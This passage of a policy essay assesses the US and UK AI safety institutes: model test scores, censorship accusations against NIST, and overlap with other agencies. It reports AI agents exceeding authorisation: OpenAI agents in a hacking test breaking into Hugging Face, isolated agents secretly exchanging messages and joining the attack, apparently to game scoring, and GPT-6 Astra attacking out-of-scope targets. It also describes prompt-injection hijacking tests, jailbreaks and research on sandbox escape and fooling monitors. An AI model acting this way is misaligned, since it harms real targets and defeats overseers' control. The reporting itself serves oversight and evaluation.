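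The center then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, whose outer safeguards it had switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. These are five of the nine capability tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 software into attacks | 21% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive: 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 80% |
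| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 75% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% |

PortBench is the only private test of the five, so a developer can't train a model on its questions. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

To combine such scores, the center uses a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a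 task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The center's single number gives a rough measure of how far China is behind, though it doesn't show a model's particular strengths and depends on which tests the center includes and how it weights them. The center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released four months earlier. UK AISI found a similar gap of four to seven months in hacking for both models.

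The center also tested how well models resist agent hijacking, which NIST calls "a key area of focus" for the center. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each case. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

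GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a known jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The biology test measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would learn.

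Most of this is what a government would want to know about a rival's technology. CAISI also reports download counts, which are hard to connect to effective altruism. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking noted that the model had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period.

Political pressure would be a more likely source of bias in these reports, but the center has published some unwelcome results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates" and reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. Seven months later, the center reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

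### Loss of control as the better test

Studying a subject is evidence of capture only if a captured institute would study it more than an ordinary security agency would. Work on hacking and biological weapons is therefore poor evidence, because intelligence services worry about both, as effective altruists do. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts as part of that model's testing.

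Research on loss of control is a better test of whether the institutes follow effective-altruist priorities, because funders close to effective altruism had supported it for years before the institutes existed, while conventional security agencies showed much less public interest. It became a weaker test in 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended research on controlling AI for military reasons, and weaker again in 2026, when AI agents began attacking real organisations.

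There is little American evidence on this test. The closest example before June 2025 is the set of AI development tasks. People who fear losing control of AI closely watch models' ability to do such tasks, because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can supervise it. The US institute also gave a more ordinary reason for the tasks, which was that a model unable to hack might still help someone build one that could.

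Since then the center seems to have published no report mainly on loss of control. The closest is its recent item on preparing for incidents in training and testing, which followed a summer of such incidents. In March, NIST (2026) listed the center's five areas of focus: adoption of AI in the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

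This gap is more significant because alignment is Christiano's own field, and he was head of AI safety for most of this period. If he had bent the agenda toward his beliefs, we would expect to see it in alignment research. He may have done alignment work in evaluations that the center never published, but critics would need some evidence of that.

About as many of UK AISI's posts this year concern loss of control as hacking. The institute has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, and built a test of whether agents can escape the sealed environments in which testers run them. Its Alignment Project, which the count excludes because it gives grants, has raised £27m and chosen its first 60 projects.

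UK AISI also published more on the subject after it dropped "safety" from its name. At least seven of its posts from March to December 2025 are mainly about it. Its 2024 posts include one clear example, a plan for developing structured arguments that future AI systems are safe.

Effective altruists have got much of what they wanted from UK AISI. This doesn't prove capture, because the British government named loss of control as one of the institute's subjects in November 2023. But people with ties to the movement helped set up the institute, and critics can fairly say its mandate reflected those people's beliefs. Defenders of the research need evidence that loss of control is a real danger, and they had little in 2023.

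### Were the risks speculative?

Even sympathetic observers had doubts at the time. Kaushik, who defended Christiano's appointment, referred to "hypothetical risks", and the House Science Committee members complained about self-referential research. The o1 test results support these doubts. UK AISI found that o1 failed every cyberattack planning and execution task that required the skill of a security apprentice or above, though the institute had few such tasks. The US institute wrote that it was uncertain how o1's skill in biology translated into real-world risk, partly because it had no data from laboratory studies.

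The institutes were preparing for models that didn't exist yet. Whether this was foresight or speculation depended on how quickly models improved, and their hacking ability improved very quickly. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of UK AISI's results, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

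Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the institute's simulated corporate network, the 32-step test that UK AISI and CAISI later gave to Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by July four publicly released closed models had completed the whole attack, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. AI-assisted hacking can no longer reasonably be called a hypothetical danger, although these figures don't measure how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed.

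The fear that AI agents would take harmful actions nobody had authorised has also gained support. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that week that Hugging Face had fended them off with real effort, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later reported that the agents had broken in. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

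Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) treated the Hugging Face incident as more important than that week's dispute between the US and China over whose models other countries should use. Chatham House is a foreign policy institute, so concern about uncontrolled agents had spread beyond effective altruism.

UK AISI ran simulations to see how often models would attack targets outside their assignment, after agents in one of its tests acted against real targets. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had turned off OpenAI's protections against hacking, so the public version might behave differently.

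Critics can point out that the Hugging Face attack and the British incident both began in hacking tests, where people had told the agents to break into systems. METR thought that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. That is very different from an AI system seeking power over humanity. But the agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, and their targets were real. UK AISI's research on monitoring and confining agents addresses a problem that has already occurred, whatever first drew its staff to the subject.

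None of this is much evidence about the chance of human extinction. An agent breaking out of a test environment is some evidence that people could lose control of more capable systems, but one company's security breach is very far from a permanent loss of human control. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-five chance that most people will die still rests on judgment rather than on anything the institutes have measured.

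The evidence on biological weapons is also much weaker than the evidence on hacking. A randomised trial published in February 2026 found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant help with biology, though a modest benefit remains possible. The trial's results don't extend to trained biologists or to the models of late 2026. Still, they show why a high score on biology questions isn't enough to establish a danger. The US institute acknowledged this in its o1 report and suggested studies of people doing practical laboratory work. A new trial with current models and some scientifically trained participants would be more useful than another set of questions.

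## Did the US institute's work serve censorship?

The US institute's published tests covered hacking, biology and AI development, not politics, but some critics say it helped the government control what AI models tell people. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained of censorship "under the guise of national security" but gave no example in his department's statement.

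### Cruz's case

Senator Ted Cruz had made a fuller case on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee debated a bill to give the institute a basis in law. He complained that NIST's new guide to generative AI listed misinformation, environmental damage and social bias among the technology's risks. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials".

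The committee rejected some of Cruz's amendments but accepted one that Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) called the "no woke AI" amendment. "Woke" is a hostile label for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. According to the wording quoted by Transformer, the amendment would have required the president to forbid federal agencies to issue guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A disparate impact assessment checks whether a system gives one group worse results, even unintentionally.

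Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought the amendment would gut President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and any later federal action. In a statement quoted by IT Brew, a spokesperson said the committee's Democratic leadership had accepted the amendment to avoid delay and expected to fix the bill later. The bill never became law. The amendment would have restrained agencies rather than AI models, and it would have barred only one kind of government pressure, so officials could still have pushed developers in the opposite political direction.

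Six weeks later, Cruz explained in his letter to RAND how he thought the censorship worked. He wrote that the Biden administration had coerced social media companies into removing posts, including some about the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, and that it now wanted to control AI while the technology was still young. RAND had held Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation before it helped with Biden's order. Cruz said the safety reports that the order required from developers would show how well a model conformed to "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards".

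He also cited a 2024 RAND paper that suggested the government could set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", for example by regulating training data or requiring filters on model outputs. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his five requests. He wanted information on RAND's federal grants for work on misinformation and AI, its meetings with federal employees around the time of the order, and everything it had researched for the government since January 2021.

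### How guidance could become pressure

Cruz's argument is more convincing without the claim that officials planned this. If NIST lists misinformation as a risk of generative AI, a developer that sells to the government or fears a lawsuit will want to show that it followed the official guide. Its staff must then decide which claims are misinformation, and the safest course is to follow the authorities' current view. A model trained that way in early 2021 might have refused to discuss a laboratory origin for Covid-19, which US intelligence agencies later treated as a real possibility. Chatbot users are less likely to complain than people whose posts a platform removes, because they may not know what the chatbot could have told them.

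Legislators can also give voluntary guidance more force. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, offered companies accused of algorithmic discrimination a defence that depended partly on following NIST's risk framework or a similar one. The act covered decisions such as those about jobs and loans rather than a chatbot's opinions, but a legislature could use the same method for speech.

NIST can't fine anyone, but that doesn't settle whether the institute's work served censorship. We also need to know what NIST asked developers to do about lawful speech, and whether the institute or another part of NIST made the request.

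### The three NIST documents

Cruz was attacking NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a generative AI supplement to the agency's general guide to managing AI risks. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory was responsible for it, with help from a public working group. The institute was a separate part of NIST.

The guide covers 12 risks. One is "information integrity", which includes both honest errors and deliberate disinformation. Another covers hateful material, including "denigrating or stereotypical content". The entry on bias cites image generators that show too few women when asked for pictures of doctors or judges. Much of this content is lawful in the United States, so Cruz was right that NIST encouraged developers to treat some lawful speech as a problem to manage. But the guide's "suggested actions" were voluntary, and NIST told organisations they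 could adapt the guide to their own goals.

A developer can overcorrect for bias. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as members of various races. Google had been trying to make Gemini's pictures more diverse. But this happened five months before NIST published the final guide, so it isn't evidence that the guide changed what a model produced.

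The second document, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), covers ways to identify material that AI has made or altered. A developer can watermark an image by changing its pixels in a pattern that software can detect, and can also attach a signed record of the image's origin and edits. If an image has neither, other software can look for signs that AI made it.

NIST named disinformation as one of the harms in this area, but these methods trace where something came from and don't judge whether its message is true. NIST warned that a genuine picture can mislead and that a label can create false trust. The section of its non-binding advice on preventing harmful output deals with sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

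One passage comes closer to what Cruz feared. NIST suggested that analysts at social media platforms or "specialized civil society organizations" could use detection software to decide "what responses may be appropriate". Cruz has accused nonprofits of helping the government censor social media, and he could reasonably ask what responses NIST had in mind. But NIST didn't recommend that anyone remove political material.

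The institute's share of the work on the synthetic content report is unclear. The title page lists only NIST, and in a summary that September NIST (2024) described the work as its own. But the institute announced the report as its first guidance on the subject, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. The institute should therefore share responsibility for it.

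The NIST report may also have a link to RAND. NIST lists it as the work of Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (2024), and a Bilva Chandra co-wrote the RAND paper that Cruz criticised. The two Chandras are probably the same person, although NIST's listing doesn't confirm it. If so, someone who had worked on misinformation at RAND went on to write about synthetic content for NIST. The NIST report left regulation out of its scope and did not include RAND's proposals for regulating moderation.

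The third document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is clearly the US AI Safety Institute's own work. It is draft guidance on stopping people from using AI to build weapons, hack computers or make abusive sexual images. It expressly leaves out "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" and refers readers to other guides for those.

The introduction's list of misuses does include one vague item, "aid deception and obfuscation", which a critic might take to mean misinformation. The words probably come from Biden's order, which used "deception or obfuscation" to describe how an AI model might escape human control. When the institute listed known misuse risks for developers to consider, it left deception out.

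The phrase is also missing from the introduction to the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute dropped the sentence that excluded bias, but it still sent readers to the generative-AI guide for other risks. It added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, but none on misinformation. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST described the recommended practices as voluntary.

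The evidence only partly supports Cruz's claim about compulsory reports. Biden's order did connect developers' reports to NIST guidance, but that guidance was about red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The institute wrote its misuse draft under that part of the order. NIST wrote the generative-AI guide, which has entries on misinformation and bias, under a different part. The misuse guidance was still a draft when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

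The institute had ties to the rest of NIST. Elham Tabassi, its chief technology officer, is named in the acknowledgements of both the generative-AI guide and the synthetic content report. Critics can fairly say that the institute's leaders knew about the agency's work on misinformation and in some cases helped with it, but not that everything NIST published was the institute's policy.

### Looking for a case of jawboning

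To prove jawboning, a critic needs to show that an official made a request about lawful speech, backed it with a threat or inducement, and thereby affected what people could say or read.

The threat can come from someone without formal power. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books itself. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it said the test was whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech.

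The effect of official pressure on platforms' decisions can be hard to prove. Cruz opened his letter to RAND with a phrase from Justice Alito's dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), about "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" on social media, but misattributed it to Justice Thomas. The majority dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully, because the plaintiffs had not tied the platforms' decisions closely enough to pressure from officials.

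NIST's generative-AI guide contains a general request about lawful content but no threat. Nobody has shown that the guide changed a model's answers. There seems to be no public record of the institute even asking a developer to change lawful political or factual output.

Cruz never names the institute in the argument he makes in his RAND letter. He came closer in a 2025 letter to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that belonged to the institute's consortium of research partners. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he wrote that NIST had tasked the consortium's members with promoting AI "fairness", and that the real aim was a regulatory framework that "could be used for policing speech". He was describing a possible use, and he identified no speech that the consortium had policed.

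Cruz returned to the subject in a September 2025 report in which he accused the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of directing social media companies to moderate posts about elections. According to MeriTalk, CISA officials said they had helped states notify platforms about misinformation and had never instructed or coerced the companies. Cruz also said that NIST "had begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI", citing its AI guidance and ARIA, its programme that tests AI products for risks including offensive speech.

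Cruz could support his accusation against CISA with contacts between officials and companies about what people had posted, whereas for NIST he pointed to published guidance and a testing programme. A test for offensive speech can influence a developer that wants a good score, but running such a test is far from making a company suppress an opinion.

Cruz also held two Senate hearings on jawboning in October 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee notices describe pressure on technology companies, particularly over Covid-19 and elections, and don't mention the institute. In March 2025, House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting lawful speech in AI products. If the institute had messaged any of them about a chatbot's political answers, the message ought to be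 in those files. The committee doesn't seem to have published one.

Lutnick's department has also held the institute's records since early 2025 and has strong reason to release any embarrassing email. No one has released one, which is fairly good evidence that the institute didn't pressure developers over speech. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the institute gave developers private feedback on their models and officials could have made requests by phone.

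### The Trump administration's own instructions

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its research agreement with members of the institute's consortium, the group Cruz had complained about. NIST removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, as well as work on labelling synthetic content and tracking its origin. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

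That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its risk framework. The same day, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its examples was a model, apparently Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to the order, a neutral model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. Trump told the White House budget office, rather than the center, to write the detailed rules.

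Defenders of the order can say that a government is entitled to choose what it buys, just as a school can choose its textbooks. Trump also wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. These are good answers to a charge of outright censorship. But a developer may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for federal agencies, and the purchasing rule would then influence the answers private users get, much as Cruz feared NIST's guidance would.

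The center has measured political content too. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it reported that the Chinese company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American comparison models. The testers had to decide which political claims were false or misleading to produce this figure. Critics of NIST's work on misinformation were worried about government judgments of that kind.

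The center had a good reason to measure the Chinese government's censorship in DeepSeek's models. Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the Communist Party's political line, and Americans choosing a model benefit from knowing that. People could still download the models after the evaluation. The center doesn't seem to have scored any model on its answers about American party politics, which would be much harder to defend.

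The same three-part test gives these results for both administrations:

| Government action | Request about lawful content? | Threat or inducement? | Known effect on lawful speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative-AI guide, 2024 | Yes, in general terms | No threat; following official guidance may help a company's reputation | None shown |
| The institute's misuse drafts, 2024 and 2025 | One vague phrase about deception, later dropped | None found | None shown |
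| Revised research agreement, 2025 | Yes, but to research partners | A place in the consortium | None shown |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Yes, for models that agencies buy | Federal contracts | Plausible, but not shown |
| The center's DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 | No | Bad publicity | None shown |

By this standard, neither the old institute nor the renamed center censored anyone. The July 2025 order comes closest of the five because it ties money to a model's political content, although the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Under a looser standard, by which officials censor whenever they call an idea a risk, both administrations would be guilty, because NIST warned about stereotypes and Trump warned about DEI.

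A critic could still defend the difference by arguing that equity, unlike neutrality, is a political goal, but someone in government has to decide which answers are neutral. Trump's budget office has that job now, but a later president could keep the purchasing rule and tell officials to apply a different definition.

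## Do the institutes duplicate existing agencies?

A critic with no suspicions about effective altruism or censorship could still want to close the US center because other bodies might be able to do its job. Regulators already know how hospitals, banks and airlines use AI, intelligence agencies know what attackers want, and private evaluators test models. If these bodies are enough, the center wastes its budget, however small, and gives companies another office to deal with.

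How much the institutes duplicate existing agencies depends on the task. Several bodies now test models for hacking skills, and NIST has overlapping programmes. But the regulators critics mention most often do almost none of the center's work.

### The case for existing agencies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is the best-known advocate of relying on existing agencies. In a 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he argued that existing laws, agencies and courts already dealt with AI, contrary to claims that it was an unregulated "Wild West". He suggested that some agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, might be regulating it too much. In House testimony in March 2024 (published by R Street), he asked Congress to build on existing powers sector by sector instead of creating "an entirely new regulatory superstructure for AI". The libertarian magazine Reason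 quotes him as saying that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" during the digital revolution and "does not need a Department of AI now".

In Congress, Ted Cruz has taken a similar position. Government Technology reports that he opposed a bill from his fellow Republican John Thune to give NIST a bigger role. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* introduces his own bill, which would let companies ask for changes to federal rules that get in the way of a new AI product. Agencies could grant exemptions for two years at a time. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Cruz told a hearing that people who make or use AI would otherwise "have to follow the same laws as everyone else".

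Some people with different politics agree about the regulators. Jack Corrigan, an analyst at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that agencies should work out how far their existing powers reach and ask for targeted new ones where they find gaps. The AI Now Institute, which wants much tougher rules for AI companies, also notes that existing agencies can regulate particular uses of AI.

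The critics are right about particular uses of AI, which can raise questions that an expert in language models couldn't settle. When a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in scans, somebody has to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the Food and Drug Administration has long experience of judging medical evidence. A bank that uses AI to approve loans raises questions about discrimination and credit risk, which financial regulators understand better than AI specialists do.

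But Thierer was arguing against a new regulator, and the center doesn't regulate anyone. In an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, he and Neil Chilson opposed a licensing agency for AI because dozens of agencies already have the relevant policy expertise. They conceded that there might be "some advantage in collecting the technical expertise in one place", which comes close to describing the center.

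Sector regulators also get involved too late to replace the center. They usually deal with an AI system once somebody wants to use it in their field, whereas the center tests some models before release. A model that can break into corporate networks endangers hospitals, banks and airlines alike, so no single regulator has reason to build a test for that ability. Other agencies can use what the center develops. Edwards reports that in March 2026 the center began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government.

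### The work compared

In the table, "Main" means a body leads the work or does most of what is publicly known. "Part" means it contributes or does a smaller share, a dash means it has no known role, and a question mark means too little is public to judge. Classified work could change several entries, especially for the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and companies defend their own networks.

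| Function | US institute or center | Rest of NIST | Energy Department labs | NSA | CISA | Sector regulators | Private evaluators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Main | – | Part | Part | ? | – | Part | Overlap since June 2026 |
| Cyber testing | Main (unclassified) | – | Part | Main (classified) | Part | – | Part | Overlap |
| Biological and chemical testing | Main | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | Shared work |
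| Nuclear testing | Part | – | Main | – | – | – | – | Shared, with Energy in the lead |
| Standards | Part | Main | – | Part | Part | Part | Part | Overlap, mostly inside NIST |
| Evaluation of foreign models | Main | – | ? | ? | ? | – | Part | Some overlap; few public government reports besides the center's |
| Rules for use in a sector | – | – | – | – | – | Main | – | No overlap; a gap where no regulator is responsible |

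The overlap within NIST gets little attention from critics, though it may be the easiest to fix. In July 2026 the agency launched a separate platform called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will grade models on data their developers cannot get elsewhere. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the platform's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST also runs the AI Consortium, which used to belong to the institute. *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (ANSI, 2026) describes six task groups, including some on testing and measurement.

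The genomics tests need not repeat the center's work, because testing whether a model helps researchers is different from testing whether it helps someone make a pathogen. But the methods are much the same. Both groups have to keep test questions out of training data, decide how many attempts a model gets and work out how much of a score is luck. NIST could reasonably put one team in charge of those problems. This overlap would justify a reorganisation, but not ending the center's security testing.

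In other areas, nobody does enough. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, an older test checks only whether the booking is correct. Testers would have to examine every step to notice any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Closing the center would leave fewer people to work on this.

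### How TRAINS divides the work

The US institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce (TRAINS) in November 2024 so that agencies could test models together. The institute chaired the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

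Each member lends specialists, equipment or other resources, and they work together to develop tests, attack the models and assess the risks. The center contributes its agreements with the developers. A company can give the center a model with weakened safeguards, and the center can bring in a weapons specialist from another agency to help test it. Without this arrangement, each agency might have to negotiate its own access, and the company would have to answer the same technical questions several times.

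President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already divided much of the work among agencies. It put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks before release, and directed the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability. It expressly left nuclear risk out of the institute's job and assigned it to the Energy Department.

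The government therefore tried to avoid duplication from early on, though it didn't divide the work perfectly. Biden's 2023 executive order had also told the Energy Department to build tools for assessing biological and chemical threats. NIST has published little about how TRAINS works in practice, such as who decides when two members want to run the same test, so outsiders can't tell how much duplication it has prevented.

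### Why nuclear testing belongs elsewhere

Testing chatbots for nuclear weapons knowledge is the clearest example of work that an older agency can do and the center can't. A tester has to know the right answer to tell whether a chatbot's advice about a warhead is useful, but American law makes most information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment somebody produces it. A tester without clearance couldn't distinguish a dangerous detail from plausible nonsense. The test questions are sensitive too, because a well-chosen one can reveal which problem a bomb designer needs to solve.

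The Energy Department has the expertise to test AI models for nuclear risks. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's warheads, and its laboratories have designed them since the 1940s. In 2024 the administration began working with Anthropic to test whether Claude gave away dangerous nuclear information. It later gave the company a list of warning signs that revealed no weapons secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

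This case supports the critics' argument, because an old agency found a developer, tested its model and improved its safeguards without needing the institute to run the project. It is weaker evidence for closing the center, since the same specialists don't know how to find every flaw in an AI agent or compare Chinese and American models. Biology also differs from nuclear physics in that much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, so an unclassified team can do more useful work.

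The center could still make it easier to test AI models for nuclear risks. Edwards reports that it has worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. These methods might let the Energy Department test a model without showing the developer its questions or seeing the model's inner workings. If the center gets them to work, several agencies will benefit from one investment.

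### Could private evaluators replace the center?

Private evaluators already do some of the same work. METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and contractors such as SecureBio have helped the center with biology tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests that Scale AI made with the center to help agencies judge AI risks in chemistry. Private firms can also pay more than the government and hire foreign nationals whom federal agencies would have to turn away.

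The case for replacing the center with universities or companies is strongest for open-weight models. They could have run most of the published tests on GLM-5.2. They would have had more trouble comparing it with American models, because developers don't let everyone test those models with the safeguards off.

The main weakness of private testing is that developers control access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what these evaluators see and stop using them. The center also depends on developers' consent, but a company has more reason to satisfy a government tester than to satisfy a contractor it pays. Private evaluators also generally lack classified intelligence about which attacks foreign governments are planning.

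Private testers may also lack independence. Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. METR grew out of Christiano's testing project, so replacing the center with METR would do little to satisfy a critic who objects to Christiano's beliefs. A private market might eventually offer testers with a wider range of backgrounds, but someone would need to check their competence and finances.

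Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the companies are also hiring outside evaluators. Private evaluators could sensibly do the routine testing, while the government checks a sample of it and runs the tests that need secret information. No public plan divides the work that way. The voluntary accord of September 2026 relies on auditors the companies hire, and the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

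### The June 2026 dispute

In June 2026, some Trump administration officials complained that the president's new order duplicated the center's work by assigning it to another group, according to the Hindustan Times. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It required them to consult the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, but did not mention the center.

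The officials had a good case, because the new group duplicated the center's pre-release testing of commercial models. The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, nearly two years before the order, and had since completed dozens of evaluations. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme of this kind when Trump signed the order.

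The NSA can reply that it is seven decades older than the center and that Biden had already asked it to develop classified hacking tests. It also knows about software flaws and foreign hacking operations that the center's staff may never hear of. The center's May 2026 agreements allowed testing in classified settings, which brought its work closer to the NSA's. The NSA therefore had the stronger claim to secret cyber tests, though the center had the working relationships with developers.

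The NSA and the center don't have to run the same tests. The NSA could check whether a model helps with attacks known from intelligence, while the center runs tests that other researchers can inspect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on the center's evaluations and expertise. Transformer later reported that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was developing. If the agencies share results, they can avoid most of the wasted effort.

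The NSA's ambitions may be broader than that. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the new programme, although its deputy director wouldn't say which companies had joined. But the order's benchmark covers only hacking, so it gives no reason to stop the center's work on biology and chemistry.

The public would also lose some information if the NSA took over. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. Many security professionals who protect power companies and other essential services would never see the results. The center used to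 publish at least some of its findings on American models, and those professionals could use them.

The Super Intelligence Force may create another overlap. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. The center was already those companies' main government contact on testing. The Force could leave that job with the center and resolve disputes between agencies, but it could also give companies a third set of officials to deal with. The critics' concern about too many offices now applies more to the bodies added in 2026 than to the one founded in 2023.

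### The British division of labour

Britain tried the sector-regulator approach before it founded an institute. In March 2023 the government proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles to AI in their own fields, and decided against creating a new one. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would deal with medical software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with banks. The same government founded the AI Safety Institute eight months later, evidently because it thought another body had to test the models themselves.

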